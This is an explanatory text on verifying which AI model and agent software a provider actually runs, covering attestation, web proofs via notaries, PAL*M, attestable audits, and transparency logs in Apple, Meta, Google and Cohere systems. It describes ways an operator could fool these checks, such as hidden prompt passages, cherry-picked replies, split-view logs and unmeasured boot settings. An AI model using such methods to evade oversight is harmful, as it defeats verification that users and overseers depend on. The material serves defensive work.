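Schnabl and colleagues tried this with Llama-3.1-8B, compressed to 4 bits, in AWS Nitro Enclaves, which have no GPU. They sent 500 prompts from each of three benchmarks. On MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, the model in the enclave scored 51.4%, while a 16-bit version on an ordinary GPU scored 58.9%. The enclave probably caused little of this gap, because the compressed model scored 52.6% outside the enclave on the same number of processor cores. The share of toxic answers was similar, at 2.4% in the enclave and 2.6% on the GPU.

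The enclave produced 1.84 tokens per second, while the GPU produced 202. Generating 100,000 tokens cost $5.80 in the enclave, 2.2 times the $2.61 it cost on the same cores without an enclave. The same output cost $0.12 on the GPU, so the cores without an enclave were 21.7 times as expensive as the GPU. Schnabl and colleagues expect that GPUs with confidential computing could reduce the total overhead to about five times.

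Their protocol also lets a provider audit a compressed model and serve the full one, with evidence that one came from the other. But the two can behave differently, as the MMLU scores show, so the audit is only an approximate guide to the model that users get. The auditor shares the secret tests with a regulator, but users see only a hash of them. That hash is as meaningless to users as the hash of the model was, so they have to trust the regulator that the tests are worth passing.

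Keeping the tests secret has a benefit, however, because a provider can't rehearse against them the way an operator can against a public guardrail. But an audit applies only to the exact model tested, while Proof-of-Guardrail lets an operator rewrite its secret prompt every day without changing the wrapper's measurement. Jin and colleagues consider this flexibility an advantage over audits.

### PAL\*M

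Laminator needs all its data inside one enclave, which rules out large language models. *PAL*M* (Chantasantitam, Caulfield and colleagues, 2026) extends the approach to these models with Intel TDX and an NVIDIA H100 GPU. It defines a property as a statement about how an operation relates its inputs to its outputs, for example that fine-tuning one model on a certain dataset with certain settings produced another. The evidence contains the GPU's report and hashes of the models, dataset and settings, so the provider can keep the weights and data secret.

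Large training datasets stay on an ordinary disk, and the training program reads records from it in random order. As with model weights on a disk, an operator could alter a record between hashing and use. PAL\*M therefore hashes each record as the program reads it and multiplies the hashes together modulo a large prime q:

MSH = h(b₁) × h(b₂) × … × h(bₙ) mod q

Suppose the prime q is 97 (the real one has 2,048 bits) and three records have the hashes 5, 11 and 20. Their product is 1,100, which leaves a remainder of 33 when divided by q, whatever order the program reads the records in. If the operator replaces the second record with one whose hash is 12, the remainder is 36. PAL\*M adds each record's position to the record before hashing it, so the operator can't hand over record 7 when the program asks for record 3.

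These are the times with the dataset on disk, where the operation uses one:

| Operation | Without PAL\*M | With PAL\*M | Added time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computing statistics for a dataset of books | 332 min | 577 min | 74% |
| Training GPT-2 | 401 min | 425 min | 6% |
| Fine-tuning Llama-3.1-8B | 258 min | 262 min | 1% |
| Compressing Llama-3.1-8B | 774 s | 813 s | 5% |
| Testing Llama-3.1-8B on MMLU | 7.8 min | 8.8 min | 13% |
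| One answer from Llama-3.1-8B | 14.5 s | 43.3 s | 198% |
| Chat sessions with 50 prompts in total | 227 s | 256 s | 13% |

Chantasantitam and colleagues report lower percentages because they divide the added time by the total time instead of by the time without PAL\*M. Hashing a record takes about 2.4 ms whatever the operation, so it slows the program most, proportionally, when the program does little else with each record. A single answer is slow because PAL\*M first spends about 27 seconds hashing the model. In the chat sessions it does this once for all 50 prompts.

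If the valve seller fine-tunes an open-weight model on its sales transcripts, it could use PAL\*M to prove which model it started from without showing anyone the transcripts. The buyer would compare the hash of the original model with the publisher's.

### Auditing a secret scaffold

A scaffold needs a further step, because the inspector examines source code but the TEE measures the finished program. Imamura's design, published in October 2026, connects the two with an attestable build. *Kettle* (2026) defines this as a build that runs inside a TEE and produces signed evidence of its inputs and outputs. The buyer doesn't need the source code, because they check this evidence instead of repeating the build.

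The seller gives the buyer two certificates. The build certificate contains the hash of the source code, the hash of the build settings and the measurement of the resulting program. The audit certificate contains the same two hashes and the results of automated checks, which might include a security scanner, a formal proof or a review by an AI model. The buyer confirms that the hashes in the two certificates match and that the seller's machine reports the measurement in the build certificate. Imamura's prototype runs a security scanner on a Python script in an SGX enclave and issues the audit certificate, but it doesn't test the other steps.

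A formal proof can show the buyer that, under stated assumptions, every message passes through the price filter. A clean fuzzing result shows only that the program did not fail during a test that fed it large numbers of unusual inputs. The seller can also run many audits and show the buyer only the favourable ones. Imamura therefore advises buyers to specify in advance the checks and settings they require.

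The seller has to repeat the audit after any change to the source code, or if the chip maker revokes the firmware version under which the enclave issued the certificate. Neither kind of certificate would cover GPT-5.1 in the OpenClaw experiment, because only OpenAI could load that model's weights into an enclave for testing.

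## Agents that call a closed model through an API

Many agents, like the one in the OpenClaw experiment, depend on a model that runs on another company's servers. Most of the strongest models are closed, meaning that their developers keep the weights secret and sell access through an API. If the valve seller builds its agent on such a model, it can attest its own machine and show the manufacturer what its scaffold does, including which server it calls. The seller can't show which weights that server loaded, because only the model's developer could supply that evidence. It can still prove without the developer's help that an answer came from the developer's server.

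### An identity document for an agent

*VET Your Agent* (Grigor, Birnbach and colleagues, 2025) describes a framework for such proofs called Verifiable Execution Traces (VET). It is meant for agents that operators present to the public as independent, such as bots that manage investments. Some developers had impersonated their own agents for financial gain, so VET assumes that the host (whoever runs the scaffold) will swap models, alter inputs and invent answers if it can. It also assumes that the outside services the agent calls, including the model's API, behave as described.

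Each agent gets an Agent Identity Document (AID), which lists the model, every tool, and how to check each of them. The sample AID for a trading bot names a dated version of GPT-4o and the address of OpenAI's API. It also gives the public key of a notary (explained below) and the hashes of two small programs, one that builds each request and one that reads each reply. For the bot's price feed, it specifies a committee of seven machines that must agree on the price. The agent's ID is the hash of the whole document, so it changes if the operator adds a tool or switches notaries.

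A manifest for the same bot would have to list the model's hash as "unknown". The AID avoids this problem by recording how a stranger can check the model's answers.

The execution trace contains each model output, tool call and tool result, with a proof for each. The verifier checks the proofs and that the steps are consistent with each other. Suppose the valve seller's stock database reports 40 valves. The next request to the model must contain 40, and the message that the manufacturer receives must match the model's reply. If the scaffold changes 40 to 400, the transcripts no longer match.

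Different components can use different kinds of proof. A TEE suits a model the operator runs itself, and a cryptographic proof suits a very small program. Grigor and colleagues prove that a trace built from sound proofs is also sound, but only against attackers that every proof in it can withstand. If the proof of the stock figure relies on Intel's hardware and the proof of the model's answer relies on a notary, a forger can falsify the trace by defeating either one.

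### How a notary can vouch for an encrypted connection

The seller can't prove what an API returned just by saving a copy of the exchange. In a TLS connection, the server's signature covers only the opening handshake. After that, both ends protect their messages with shared keys, so the seller could write a reply itself and encrypt it as the server would have.

A web proof prevents this by withholding part of the client's secret from the client. Grigor and colleagues use TLSNotary, an existing open protocol.

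1. The seller's software opens a connection to the model company's server together with a notary, a program that somebody else runs. The two carry out the client's side of the connection by multi-party computation, a technique for computing a result jointly without either party revealing its inputs. Neither of them can complete the session alone. The server needs no changes.
2. The seller sends its request and reads the reply. The notary helps to process the encrypted data but learns neither the text nor which server is at the other end.
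3. When the session ends, the notary signs a commitment to the transcript, a short value that fixes its contents without revealing them.
4. The seller gives the manufacturer the transcript and the notary's signature. It can black out parts of the transcript, such as the password-like API key that its account depends on.
5. The manufacturer checks the notary's signature, the server's certificate, and that the disclosed text fits the commitment. It then checks that the request follows the format declared in the AID, and that the message it received is the one in the reply.

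The seller could forge any transcript if it controlled the notary, so the manufacturer can insist on a public notary, such as the one the Ethereum Foundation runs, or on several independent notaries that share the role. The notary can also run in a TEE, which raised the total time from 136 to 152 seconds in a test with 32 exchanges.

The seller can also black out its secret prompt. A hidden passage could tell the model to repeat a sentence the seller wrote, and the web proof would still be genuine. The proof shows little about how the model reached its answer unless the manufacturer or an auditor sees everything in the request except the API key.

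### A cheaper proof from a proxy inside a TEE

A TEE proxy does the same job with a relay program that runs in a protected environment. The scaffold sends its request to the relay, which opens an ordinary TLS connection to the model company and checks the server's certificate. When the reply arrives, the relay signs the request and the reply with a key contained in its attestation evidence. The manufacturer checks this evidence against the relay's public code, then checks the signature. The enclave in the OpenClaw experiment could also do this, because all the agent's requests to GPT-5.1 passed through measured code.

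The proxy adds little delay because it avoids the joint computation, but it reads everything, including the prompt and the API key, so someone who can spy on the enclave's memory gets both. Grigor and colleagues point out that attacks that leak data from a TEE don't necessarily let the attacker change what the TEE computes. They therefore recommend the proxy for public data such as share prices, and web proofs for requests that contain secrets.

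### What the proofs cost, and a trading agent that uses them

Grigor and colleagues timed both methods on five models, with a request of 500 bytes and a reply of 1 KB per exchange.

| Model | Direct call | TEE proxy | Web proof, 1st message | Web proof, 32nd message |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, through RedPill | 2.18 s | 2.29 s | 3.30 s | 7.30 s |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 1.80 s | 1.97 s | 2.46 s | 6.61 s |
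| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 4.59 s | 4.68 s | 5.34 s | 8.86 s |
| Ministral 3B | 0.75 s | 0.76 s | 1.33 s | 5.94 s |
| Ministral 8B | 0.90 s | 1.06 s | 1.59 s | 6.03 s |

The proxy added at most 18%. A web proof added between 0.6 and 1.1 seconds to the first message and between 4.3 and 5.2 seconds to the 32nd, and the size of the model made little difference. The delay grows because the scaffold resends the whole conversation with each request, and the joint computation has to process all of it.

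Grigor and colleagues describe the overhead of web proofs as typically below three times the direct call. That is true of the first message, but four of the five models had exceeded that ratio by the 32nd. The ratios somewhat overstate the overhead, because the direct calls carried no earlier messages. An agent can reduce the delay by summarising old parts of the conversation.

The first version of the system used one connection for the whole conversation. It took 9.8 seconds to set up for six exchanges and couldn't handle more. The improved version opens a new connection for each message and prepares the next connection while the current one is in use, which cuts the initial wait to about 1.5 seconds.

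Notaries also limit how much data they process. The public notary in the tests accepted 4 KB of uploads per session. With the message sizes used here, the fourth request would be too long, and many agents have system prompts that alone exceed 4 KB. The researchers ran their longer tests on their own notaries, which accepted 64 KB in each direction. Someone would have to provide a public notary with a higher limit before the valve seller and the manufacturer could rely on one that neither of them runs.

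The researchers' demonstration agent, VeriTrade, trades on a decentralised exchange. It gets prices from CoinGecko and market sentiment from Polymarket through a TEE proxy, because that data is public. It then prompts Claude Haiku 4.5 for a trading decision and obtains a web proof of the answer. Each trade produces a trace that anyone can check. A decision took 5.8 seconds on average over 20 runs, compared with 4.2 seconds when a TEE proxy also handled the model's answer. This delay hardly matters for an agent that trades periodically or negotiates an order of valves.

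### The server returned this text

A valid web proof from VeriTrade shows that a server with the certificate for Anthropic's API returned a particular text in reply to a particular request. The request names a model, but the proof doesn't show which weights produced the text. If Anthropic compressed the model or sent the request to a smaller one, the proof would look the same. VET assumes this doesn't happen.

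The proof is still useful, because the manufacturer no longer has to take the valve seller's word and relies instead on a large model company, which has a reputation to protect and no interest in this particular order. A web proof can also expose a reseller, because the certificate belongs to whoever runs the server. For example, the timing tests accessed GPT-4o through RedPill, so a proof from that session would identify RedPill's server but would not show whether OpenAI had supplied the answer.

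A dishonest seller can also ask the model the same question twenty times and show the manufacturer only the reply it likes best, with a genuine proof. Or it can reuse an old proof, because VET doesn't guarantee freshness. The manufacturer could make reuse harder by including a new random number in each message and requiring that number to appear in the disclosed request, but the seller could still choose among twenty replies to the new message.

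### Anthropic's design for confidential inference

Evidence about the weights has to come from the company that holds them. *Confidential Inference Systems* (Pattern Labs and Anthropic, June 2025) describes how a model service could run inside TEEs. It distinguishes the model's owner, the customer who owns the data, and the service provider, usually a cloud company. Each wants protection from the others. For example, the owner doesn't want the cloud company to copy the weights, and the customer doesn't want anyone to read its prompts.

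In one arrangement, a key management service holds the keys that decrypt confidential data and releases them only to a TEE whose attestation evidence shows it is running the approved code. The protected area must also include the accelerators, which are GPUs or similar chips that do most of the computing. Some accelerators can isolate and attest themselves, while others must be attached as extensions of the CPU's enclave. For models with dangerous capabilities, the paper suggests that a developer might prevent even its own staff from accessing the weights, starting from initial training.

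In their paper, Pattern Labs and Anthropic require that the model's owner be able to confirm that only authorised software uses the weights. Letting the customer confirm that the genuine inference system is processing its data is "beneficial" but optional. They acknowledge that without this option the customer has to trust the model's owner. A company could therefore follow the design and protect its weights well, yet give the valve seller no evidence to pass on to the manufacturer.

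This paper describes design principles, so an outsider can verify little from it. *OpenPcc* (2026), which presents an open system for confidential inference, calls it a high-level overview without a deployable implementation.

### OpenAI's private processing and private inference

In 2026, companies that bought access to closed models argued with the developers mainly about privacy. Anthropic required business customers to accept 30 days of data retention if they wanted to use Fable 5 and Mythos 5, according to Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* (2026). Developers want to keep data because they can detect some attacks only by looking at many requests together.

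OpenAI previewed Private Safety Processing in August 2026. Automated systems check for signs of misuse across related requests, but OpenAI's staff don't see the content. OpenAI receives the category and severity of an alert, while the customer gets the full alert and can choose to share the content. Willing (2026) explains in *OpenAI Wants Enterprises to Trust Its Frontier Models With Sensitive Customer Data* that the data stays on infrastructure the customer controls. A second option, then in development, would store the data with OpenAI, encrypted with the customer's keys.

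OpenAI's *Our commitment to zero data retention* promised a technical white paper for September, and the company's documentation now refers to one. According to that documentation, customers who combine zero retention with the new system must set up their own storage. OpenAI also reserves the right to exclude particular customers from zero retention on particular models. For those customers, it keeps content in encrypted logs on infrastructure it manages, and people review that content only if the law requires it. Whatever a customer's settings, OpenAI keeps images for manual review if they may show child sexual abuse.

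A customer that controls the storage can inspect the stored data, but not what OpenAI's servers do with a prompt while they answer it. These storage rules also don't identify the model. The valve seller could use them to reassure its own clients about confidentiality, but they give the manufacturer no evidence about the agent.

OpenAI is also working on attestation. In a USENIX talk, Sai Deep Tetali, who leads OpenAI's Private Stack team, presents remote attestation and confidential computing as ways to give stronger guarantees than policy alone. In *Improving Safety with Privacy*, Tetali calls this "an open area of exploration" and lists software updates among the unsolved problems. Updates are particularly difficult for attestation because each one changes the measurements that customers have to accept.

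On 25 November 2026, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, announced that the company was testing Private Inference with a small group of customers. *OpenAI Starts Testing Private Inference* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the service processes prompts and replies in what OpenAI calls "attested confidential environments", and that the company is adding capacity for a wider release but has given no date. The Chinese news report *OpenAI测试“私密推理”* (凤凰网科技, 2026) describes the product as an alpha version without a published price. It also describes a scheme that Anthropic announced in September, which keeps data in the customer's own cloud account under the customer's keys. Like Private Safety Processing, this scheme controls who can read the data but isn't evidence of which model ran.

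Private Inference could eventually help a counterparty more, because an attested environment has to produce evidence of what it loaded. That evidence would help the manufacturer only if OpenAI published reference values, included the weights in the measurements, and let the seller pass the evidence on. OpenAI's public promises so far are about keeping customers' data secret. The pilot customers may already be able to check some of what was loaded, but outsiders can't.

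### Cohere's two verification paths

Cohere, a Canadian company that develops its own models, offers a service called Model Vault that gives each customer a separate deployment of those models. Since 16 September 2026, it has also offered an encrypted version that runs on confidential CPUs and NVIDIA GPUs. Cohere's *Remote Attestation* describes the checks this version must pass before the OHTTP proxy, a program that runs on the customer's side, sends it any data.

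The two paths correspond to the two ways of routing evidence in RFC 9334, and the hardware determines which one applies.

| | AMD SEV-SNP | Intel TDX |
|---|---|---|
| Model | Background check | Passport |
| Who judges the evidence | The customer's proxy, with NVIDIA's online service for the GPU | Intel Trust Authority, an online service |
| What the proxy receives | Raw evidence that answers its own nonce | A signed token, valid for a few minutes |
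| Where the expected values come from | Signed policy releases, recorded in a public log | The same releases, registered with Intel |

On AMD machines, the customer sees the raw evidence and needs an outside service only for the GPU, while on Intel machines it instead receives a verdict from Intel's service in the form of a token. A TDX customer already depends on Intel's keys, which limits the additional trust this requires, but someone who broke into the service could still produce false tokens. Intel therefore lets the customer check the service by submitting a token and receiving evidence that the service's programs ran unmodified in SGX enclaves.

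On both paths, the proxy encrypts each request to a key bound to the evidence, so load balancers can forward the request but can't read it. OpenGradient's *Private LLM Inference* describes the same combination of encryption and attested hardware, plus a relay that separates the client's network identity from the content of its requests.

When the product launched, Cohere had not yet released the full serving software but planned to, according to Kerner (2026), *Cohere's Model Vault now encrypts AI inference*. Cohere now describes the machine image, the container policy and the inference software as open source and reproducibly built. If so, an outsider can rebuild them and compare the results with the published policies. Without a rebuild, the customer relies on Cohere for both the proxy that checks the machines and the values it checks them against.

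Even a successful rebuild may not identify the model. Cohere's list of what it measures includes the firmware, kernel, inference workload and container policy, and the GPU's firmware and driver. The list doesn't mention the weights, so, as with NEAR AI, whether the evidence covers them depends on what the measured software checks.

Cohere also designed these checks for its customers. If the valve seller is the customer, its proxy can confirm that the deployment passed, but the manufacturer has no connection to Cohere. The seller could forward the attestation certificate that comes with every reply. But unless the signature also covers the text of the reply, the seller could attach a valid certificate to text it wrote itself. It would be better to run the seller's scaffold and the proxy together in a TEE. The manufacturer could then verify that measured software had checked Cohere's deployment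 and passed on its reply unchanged.

### A hash of secret weights

A model company can publish the hash of its weights without revealing them. Unlike a short prompt, a file with billions of numbers is impossible to guess from its hash. The hash commits the company to one file, and customers can use it to check whether the model has changed since somebody evaluated it.

Suppose a testing institute examines a closed model in an enclave that hashes the weights as it loads them. With the toy hash from earlier, weights of 7353 give a hash of 70, which the institute prints in its report. The company later includes the hash of the loaded weights in the evidence from its API servers. As long as customers see 70, they know the servers loaded the weights the institute tested. If the company trains the model a little further and the weights become 7354, the hash changes to 33, even if the company still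 sells the model under the same name.

Both the test and the service need attestation, because otherwise the company could keep reporting a score of 70 while serving any model it liked. Attestable Audits, described in the previous section, covers both by tying an audit result to the hash of the weights later used to answer users.

A matching hash shows only that the weights are the same ones the institute tested, so the test results still apply. The customer's knowledge of the model comes from those tests. The hash doesn't reveal the model's size, its training data or whether it contains a hidden backdoor. It doesn't confirm the name on the price list either, since the company chooses which name goes with which file. If the company gave the institute a weaker model under a famous name and went on selling that model, every later check would succeed.

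Behavior can also change while the weights stay the same. The company can edit its own system prompt, remove a filter or reduce how much the model reasons, as Zhang and colleagues suspected some resellers of doing. To rule this out, the evidence has to cover the serving software and its settings as well.

Some harmless changes alter the hash too. Converting the weights from 16 bits to 8 produces a different file, so a company that serves several versions needs a hash for each, and must either have each one tested or prove that it was derived from a tested one. PAL\*M can supply such a proof for compression, although it was tested on a model with only eight billion parameters. A company that updates its model every few weeks would also have to pay for frequent tests, or customers would have to accept hashes of versions that no evaluator has tested.

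The commitment can become more informative later, for example in a dispute between the manufacturer and the valve seller over a false stock figure. An arbitrator could ask the model company to show the weights to an expert bound to secrecy. The expert could hash the file, compare the hash with the evidence the manufacturer saved, and examine the model that gave the answer.

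## Apple's Private Cloud Compute and public logs of server software

Suppose the valve seller runs its whole scaffold in a TEE and tells each buyer which hashes to expect. The manufacturer checks the evidence and the hashes match, but the seller could have compiled a special build for this manufacturer, with an exception in the price filter, and given it that build's hash. Other buyers would receive different hashes, and nobody would notice unless they compared them. Even if every buyer receives the same hash, perhaps nobody outside the seller has read the program behind it.

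A transparency log, which is a public, append-only record, addresses the first problem. Clients accept a released build only if it appears in the log, so a build for one customer has to be listed alongside everyone else's. The idea comes from the IETF's Certificate Transparency standard, which uses such logs for website certificates. The logs let a website's owner discover a false certificate, though they don't stop anyone from issuing one. Trusted Computing Group's *Attestation in the age of AI* (2026) is similarly modest about server software. A hash is useful to customers only once it is tied to an audit or a published program, and a log can't guarantee that anyone inspects the software. But an operator that has to log every build can't deploy a malicious one without leaving a public record.

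Apple built a public log of server software into Private Cloud Compute (PCC), a system it introduced in 2024 for Apple Intelligence requests that are too demanding for an iPhone, iPad or Mac.

### How a phone chooses a server

Apple's *Private Cloud Compute* describes a design that starts with the identity of each server, or node. Apple takes high-resolution images of a node's components, then seals the node and activates a tamper switch. When the node reaches the data center, several Apple teams check it again while an outside observer monitors the process. If it passes, Apple issues a certificate for keys that belong to the node's Secure Enclave, the part of an Apple chip that protects keys. A phone won't send data to a node that lacks a valid certificate.

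The accounting firm EY (2026) examined this process for the year to July 2025 and judged Apple's controls effective. Members of three Apple teams must take part in each signing session, and a node must pass five checks before it gets its certificate. Apple's tools also compare the node's software measurements with the approved values in the log. EY gives no opinion on the performance or integrity of the AI services, so its report is evidence of the nodes' identity but not of how the models behave.

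The operating system is a reduced and hardened version of the one on Apple's phones and computers. It runs only code on a list that Apple has signed for that node, and nobody can extend the list while the node is running. Apple left out remote shells and debugging tools, so its staff have no login like the one on RedPill's machines. It also replaced general-purpose logging with a fixed set of reviewed logs and metrics.

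A request then goes through these steps:

1. The phone asks a load balancer for nodes. It sends a single-use credential that doesn't identify the user, and a relay run by another company hides the phone's network address.
2. The load balancer returns a small set of nodes that are probably free. It doesn't know who is asking, so it can't steer a chosen person to a chosen node.
3. The phone checks each node's certificate and attestation, and looks for a release in the public log that matches the node's measurements.
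4. The phone encrypts its request so that only the nodes that passed can decrypt it. Load balancers can forward the request but not read it.
5. A node answers and deletes the user's data.

Because of the third step, a node that runs unlogged software receives nothing it can decrypt, so Apple can't serve users from a build it has kept out of the log.

Apple promises to publish the software image of every production build within 90 days of logging it, or when the relevant software updates come out, whichever is sooner. Until then, outsiders may see only that a new release exists. A malicious build could therefore serve users for almost three months before anyone outside Apple could inspect it, but Apple could not remove its log entry without being detected.

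### Short proofs from a long log

A phone can't download the whole log for every request, so transparency logs use a Merkle tree, the kind of hash tree that Tinfoil uses for model weights. Google's *Pixel Binary Transparency Technical Details Page* describes a tree in which each leaf holds data about one operating system image for Pixel phones.

We can build a small hash tree with the toy hash from earlier (square the number, divide by 97, keep the remainder). Suppose a log holds eight releases, each with a two-digit hash. Joining two neighboring hashes and hashing the result gives their parent.

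| Level | Hashes |
|---|---|
| Releases 1 to 8 | 12, 45, 70, 31, 08, 66, 23, 89 |
| Parents of pairs | 62, 75, 49, 35 |
| Parents of those | 27, 47 |
| Root | 88 |

The log's operator signs the root. To prove that release 3, with hash 70, is in the log, the operator sends the phone an inclusion proof made up of the hashes 31, 62 and 47. The phone joins 70 and 31 and gets 75, joins 62 and 75 and gets 27, then joins 27 and 47 and gets 88, which matches the signed root. If the node is running an unlogged build with hash 73, the same steps give 32, 91 and 65. Because 65 doesn't match the root, the phone refuses to send its request.

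Each doubling of the log adds one hash to the proof. A log of eight entries (2³) needs three hashes, and a log of a million (slightly less than 2²⁰) needs 20. At 32 bytes per hash, the proof for a million entries is 640 bytes.

A consistency proof shows that the operator has only added entries. Suppose two more releases arrive, with hashes 52 and 17. Their parent is 53, and joining the old root 88 with 53 gives a new root, 94. Anyone who saved the old root needs only 53 to confirm that the first eight entries are unchanged and in the same order. If the operator had deleted release 3, the old part of the tree would no longer hash to 88. The proof needs a few more hashes when the old log's size isn't a power of two, but its size also grows slowly as the log gets longer.

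#### Split views and witnesses

An operator can satisfy both proofs and still cheat by keeping two logs, which is called a split view. The second log has the same first eight releases, but its ninth is a backdoored build with a hash of 54, which makes the root 16. The operator shows root 94 to researchers and root 16 to one victim. The victim's phone gets a valid inclusion proof for the backdoored build, and every later consistency proof also passes as long as the operator keeps showing this victim the second log.

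A witness is an independent organisation that guards against this by remembering the last root it signed and signing a new one only after checking a consistency proof from the old root. A witness that has signed root 94 for ten entries will refuse to sign root 16, because no valid proof connects them. If every phone requires signatures from a majority of a fixed group of witnesses, the operator can get both roots accepted only if at least one witness signs both. Cloudflare, an internet infrastructure company, does a similar job by checking the audit proofs of a different WhatsApp log, which records users' encryption keys.

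Apple gives researchers a tool to verify that PCC's log is consistent. That check protects phone owners to the extent that their phones get the same log as the researchers.

### What outsiders can inspect

Apple's *Security research on Private Cloud Compute* announced a Virtual Research Environment in October 2024. Anyone with a recent Mac with at least 16 GB of memory can use it to list the logged releases, download their binaries and start a release in a virtual machine. The software runs with minor changes, mostly to how it boots. Researchers can also modify it and attach a debugger, which nobody can do on a production node.

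Apple also published the source code of some security-critical parts, including the code that creates and checks a node's attestation and the program on the user's device that enforces the log rule. The licence limits use to 90 days, as the developer Saagar Jha points out in *Security Research on Private Cloud Compute* (2024), a collection of reactions with the same title as Apple's post.

Apple pays researchers up to $1 million for a remote attack that runs arbitrary code with arbitrary privileges, up to $250,000 for a way to get users' request data out of the protected area, and up to $100,000 for a way to run unattested code, which would break the link between the log and the nodes. These rewards are comparable to Apple's rewards for flaws in the iPhone's own software, so skilled researchers have a reason to look for flaws. *PCC* (2024), an early assessment by the security firm Trail of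 Bits, called the design exceptional.

Apple promises to log the measurements of all code that runs on PCC and to publish the operating system, applications and relevant executables, but it doesn't mention the model weights in either promise. Apple does say that model files get the same integrity protection as code, which should stop an intruder from altering the weights on a node. However, researchers who use the virtual environment work with demonstration models. They can learn how PCC handles a prompt, but not whether Apple has recently retrained the production model.

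### Google's servers and Gemini's technology

Until June 2026, PCC ran only on Apple chips in Apple's data centers, according to MacRumors' *Apple's Private AI Will Run on Google's Servers* (2026). Apple then began using Google Cloud for the most demanding work, including complex reasoning and agents that call tools. Apple's *Expanding Private Cloud Compute* lists the new hardware as Intel processors with TDX, NVIDIA GPUs in confidential mode, and Google's Titan security chip.

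Apple also changed the models. It built its latest Foundation Models, including those that run on its devices, with technologies behind Google's Gemini. This work builds on a multi-year agreement from January 2026, according to InfoQ (2026). Apple still controls PCC's software, and its devices trust only software that Apple has cryptographically approved.

When PCC runs on Google Cloud hardware, a phone's owner depends on more companies than before. Apple records all the Google Cloud hardware in the PCC fleet in an append-only ledger, so nobody can add an unrecorded machine unnoticed. For components that could leak user data, the attestation must also lead to at least two roots of trust from independent vendors. InfoQ explains that an attacker who compromised only Intel, only NVIDIA or only Google would therefore fail. Apple also counts the host software outside the protected virtual machine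 as part of the trusted computing base, because a malicious host might learn secrets through side channels. Patil and Lagar-Cavilla (2026) report in *Powering the next era of Confidential AI* that Apple and Google built an open-source version of that host software so that outsiders can inspect it.

Apple said in June that it would gradually complete this set of protections over the summer preview, but it didn't list which ones were missing at first. It promised to publish all the binaries, to give researchers access to live nodes in a research mode, and to update its security guide later in the year.

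The guide has changed as PCC has grown. On 7 July, ConductAtlas (2026), a service that tracks changes to companies' documents, recorded an expanded contents page. The page lists a "PCC Agent" that coordinates tool calls across nodes, and an agent for longer conversations that keeps limited state between requests. It also lists a chapter on transitive trust, in which one node checks the attestations of others on behalf of the user's device. This is a practical way to attest an agent with many parts, because the device doesn't have to check every machine that a tool call reaches. But the device has to rely on the first node's software to check the rest properly.

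Another chapter of the guide covers settings and files that Apple can send to nodes while they run. A build in the log may therefore behave differently from day to day, so anyone studying its image also has to check which settings can change. An appendix lists the affected programs.

### Private Processing for WhatsApp

Meta (2025) announced Private Processing, which is designed to let WhatsApp users have a model do tasks such as summarising their messages without Meta being able to read them. Meta required that any attempt to weaken this confidentiality either stop the system or become publicly discoverable. Meta's *Private Processing for WhatsApp Overview* (2025, revised October 2026) describes virtual machines on AMD processors with SEV-SNP, connected to NVIDIA H100 GPUs. Before sending anything, the user's device compares the server's measurements with a log that Cloudflare keeps.

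Meta names model weights among the artifacts it logs, but Apple does not name them in its promises. NCC Group, a security firm that assessed Meta's system, reports that the log also holds hashes of the language model's prompts (*Public Report*, 2025). Both would be useful in a log for the valve seller's agent.

Hess, Hussain and colleagues (2025), in *Meta WhatsApp Private Processing Security Assessment with Fix Review*, audited the system for Trail of Bits before launch. They found 28 issues, eight of them of high severity. Trail of Bits' *What we learned about TEE security from auditing WhatsApp's Private Inference* (2026) explains four of the serious ones:

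- **Start-up settings.** The virtual machine loaded environment variables after the measurement. An insider at Meta could have set one that makes Linux load an extra library, and so run malicious code behind a valid attestation. Meta now restricts the characters in these variables and rejects dangerous ones.
- **Hardware descriptions.** The tables that tell an operating system what devices it has were also unmeasured. A malicious host could have declared a fake device with access to protected memory. Meta wrote a bootloader that verifies the tables, and tampering now changes the measurement.
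- **Firmware versions.** The client believed the version number in the attestation report, but compromised old firmware can lie about its version. The client now checks the number against AMD's signed certificate.
- **Replay.** The report contained no fresh value from the client. An attacker who broke into one machine once could have saved its report and keys, set up a fake server anywhere, and deceived users indefinitely. Meta now puts a random value from each connection into the report.

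A log would not have revealed any of these attacks, because the measurement would have matched a build that Meta had properly logged even while an attacker read the messages. The first two flaws closely resemble the RedPill case, in which the operator supplied a login key from outside the measured configuration.

Trail of Bits' *Meta WhatsApp Private Processing* (2025) also lists findings that directly concern the log and the models: log entries never expired, the GPU machines didn't verify NVIDIA's attestation, and the system relied on a single honest party for its log. According to Meta's current description, the virtual machine checks the GPU's signed report as it starts and shuts down if the check fails. The machine also uses a trusted clock to enforce expiry dates and revocations. The auditors rated the reliance on one party as only informational. I think a single outside log keeper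 is still better than none, because Meta would need Cloudflare's help to show one user a different log.

NCC Group's assessment found related problems, according to CyberInsider. Log proofs weren't checked for freshness, so an attacker could have kept running an outdated image. Users' devices got certain encryption keys directly from Meta, which could have sent special keys to chosen users. The machines also started unnecessary network interfaces. Meta fixed all three problems during the audit, and devices now fetch those keys from another company's network.

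By launch, Meta had fully resolved 16 of the 28 issues Trail of Bits found and partly resolved four. It chose not to address the other eight, all of low or informational severity, and explained why. The most important unfinished item is making the builds reproducible. Trail of Bits rated the lack of reproducible builds as high severity because outsiders must reproduce and examine the images to know what the logged hashes stand for. Meta has made progress, but the builds were still not fully reproducible when Trail of Bits described the audit in April 2026.

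### Google's Private AI Compute

Google's system, introduced in November 2025, serves Gemini models on its own chips, called TPUs. The Hacker News (2025) lists protections similar to Apple's, such as isolated virtual machines, no shell access on the TPU platform, and third-party relays to hide where a request came from.

At launch, outsiders could verify less of Google's Private AI Compute than of Apple's Private Cloud Compute. Google relied on an external auditor's approval of the design and planned further independent checks for later. eWeek's *Google’s Private AI Compute Mirrors Apple’s Approach to Secure Cloud AI* reports that researchers welcomed Google's willingness to publish cryptographic digests but noted that the company still controls the infrastructure.

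NCC Group audited the system between April and September 2025. NCC Group (2025) considered its coverage reasonable overall but acknowledged limits in several areas, including the relay, a component called T-Log, and attestation between the front-end services and the model servers. It found that, under certain conditions, the timing of traffic through the relay could reveal who had sent a request. Google rated the risk as low because the traffic of many simultaneous users creates so much noise.

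| | Private Cloud Compute | Private Processing | Private AI Compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hardware | Apple chips; since June 2026 also Intel TDX and NVIDIA GPUs at Google | AMD SEV-SNP and NVIDIA H100 | Google TPUs |
| Who keeps the log | Apple | Cloudflare | Google |
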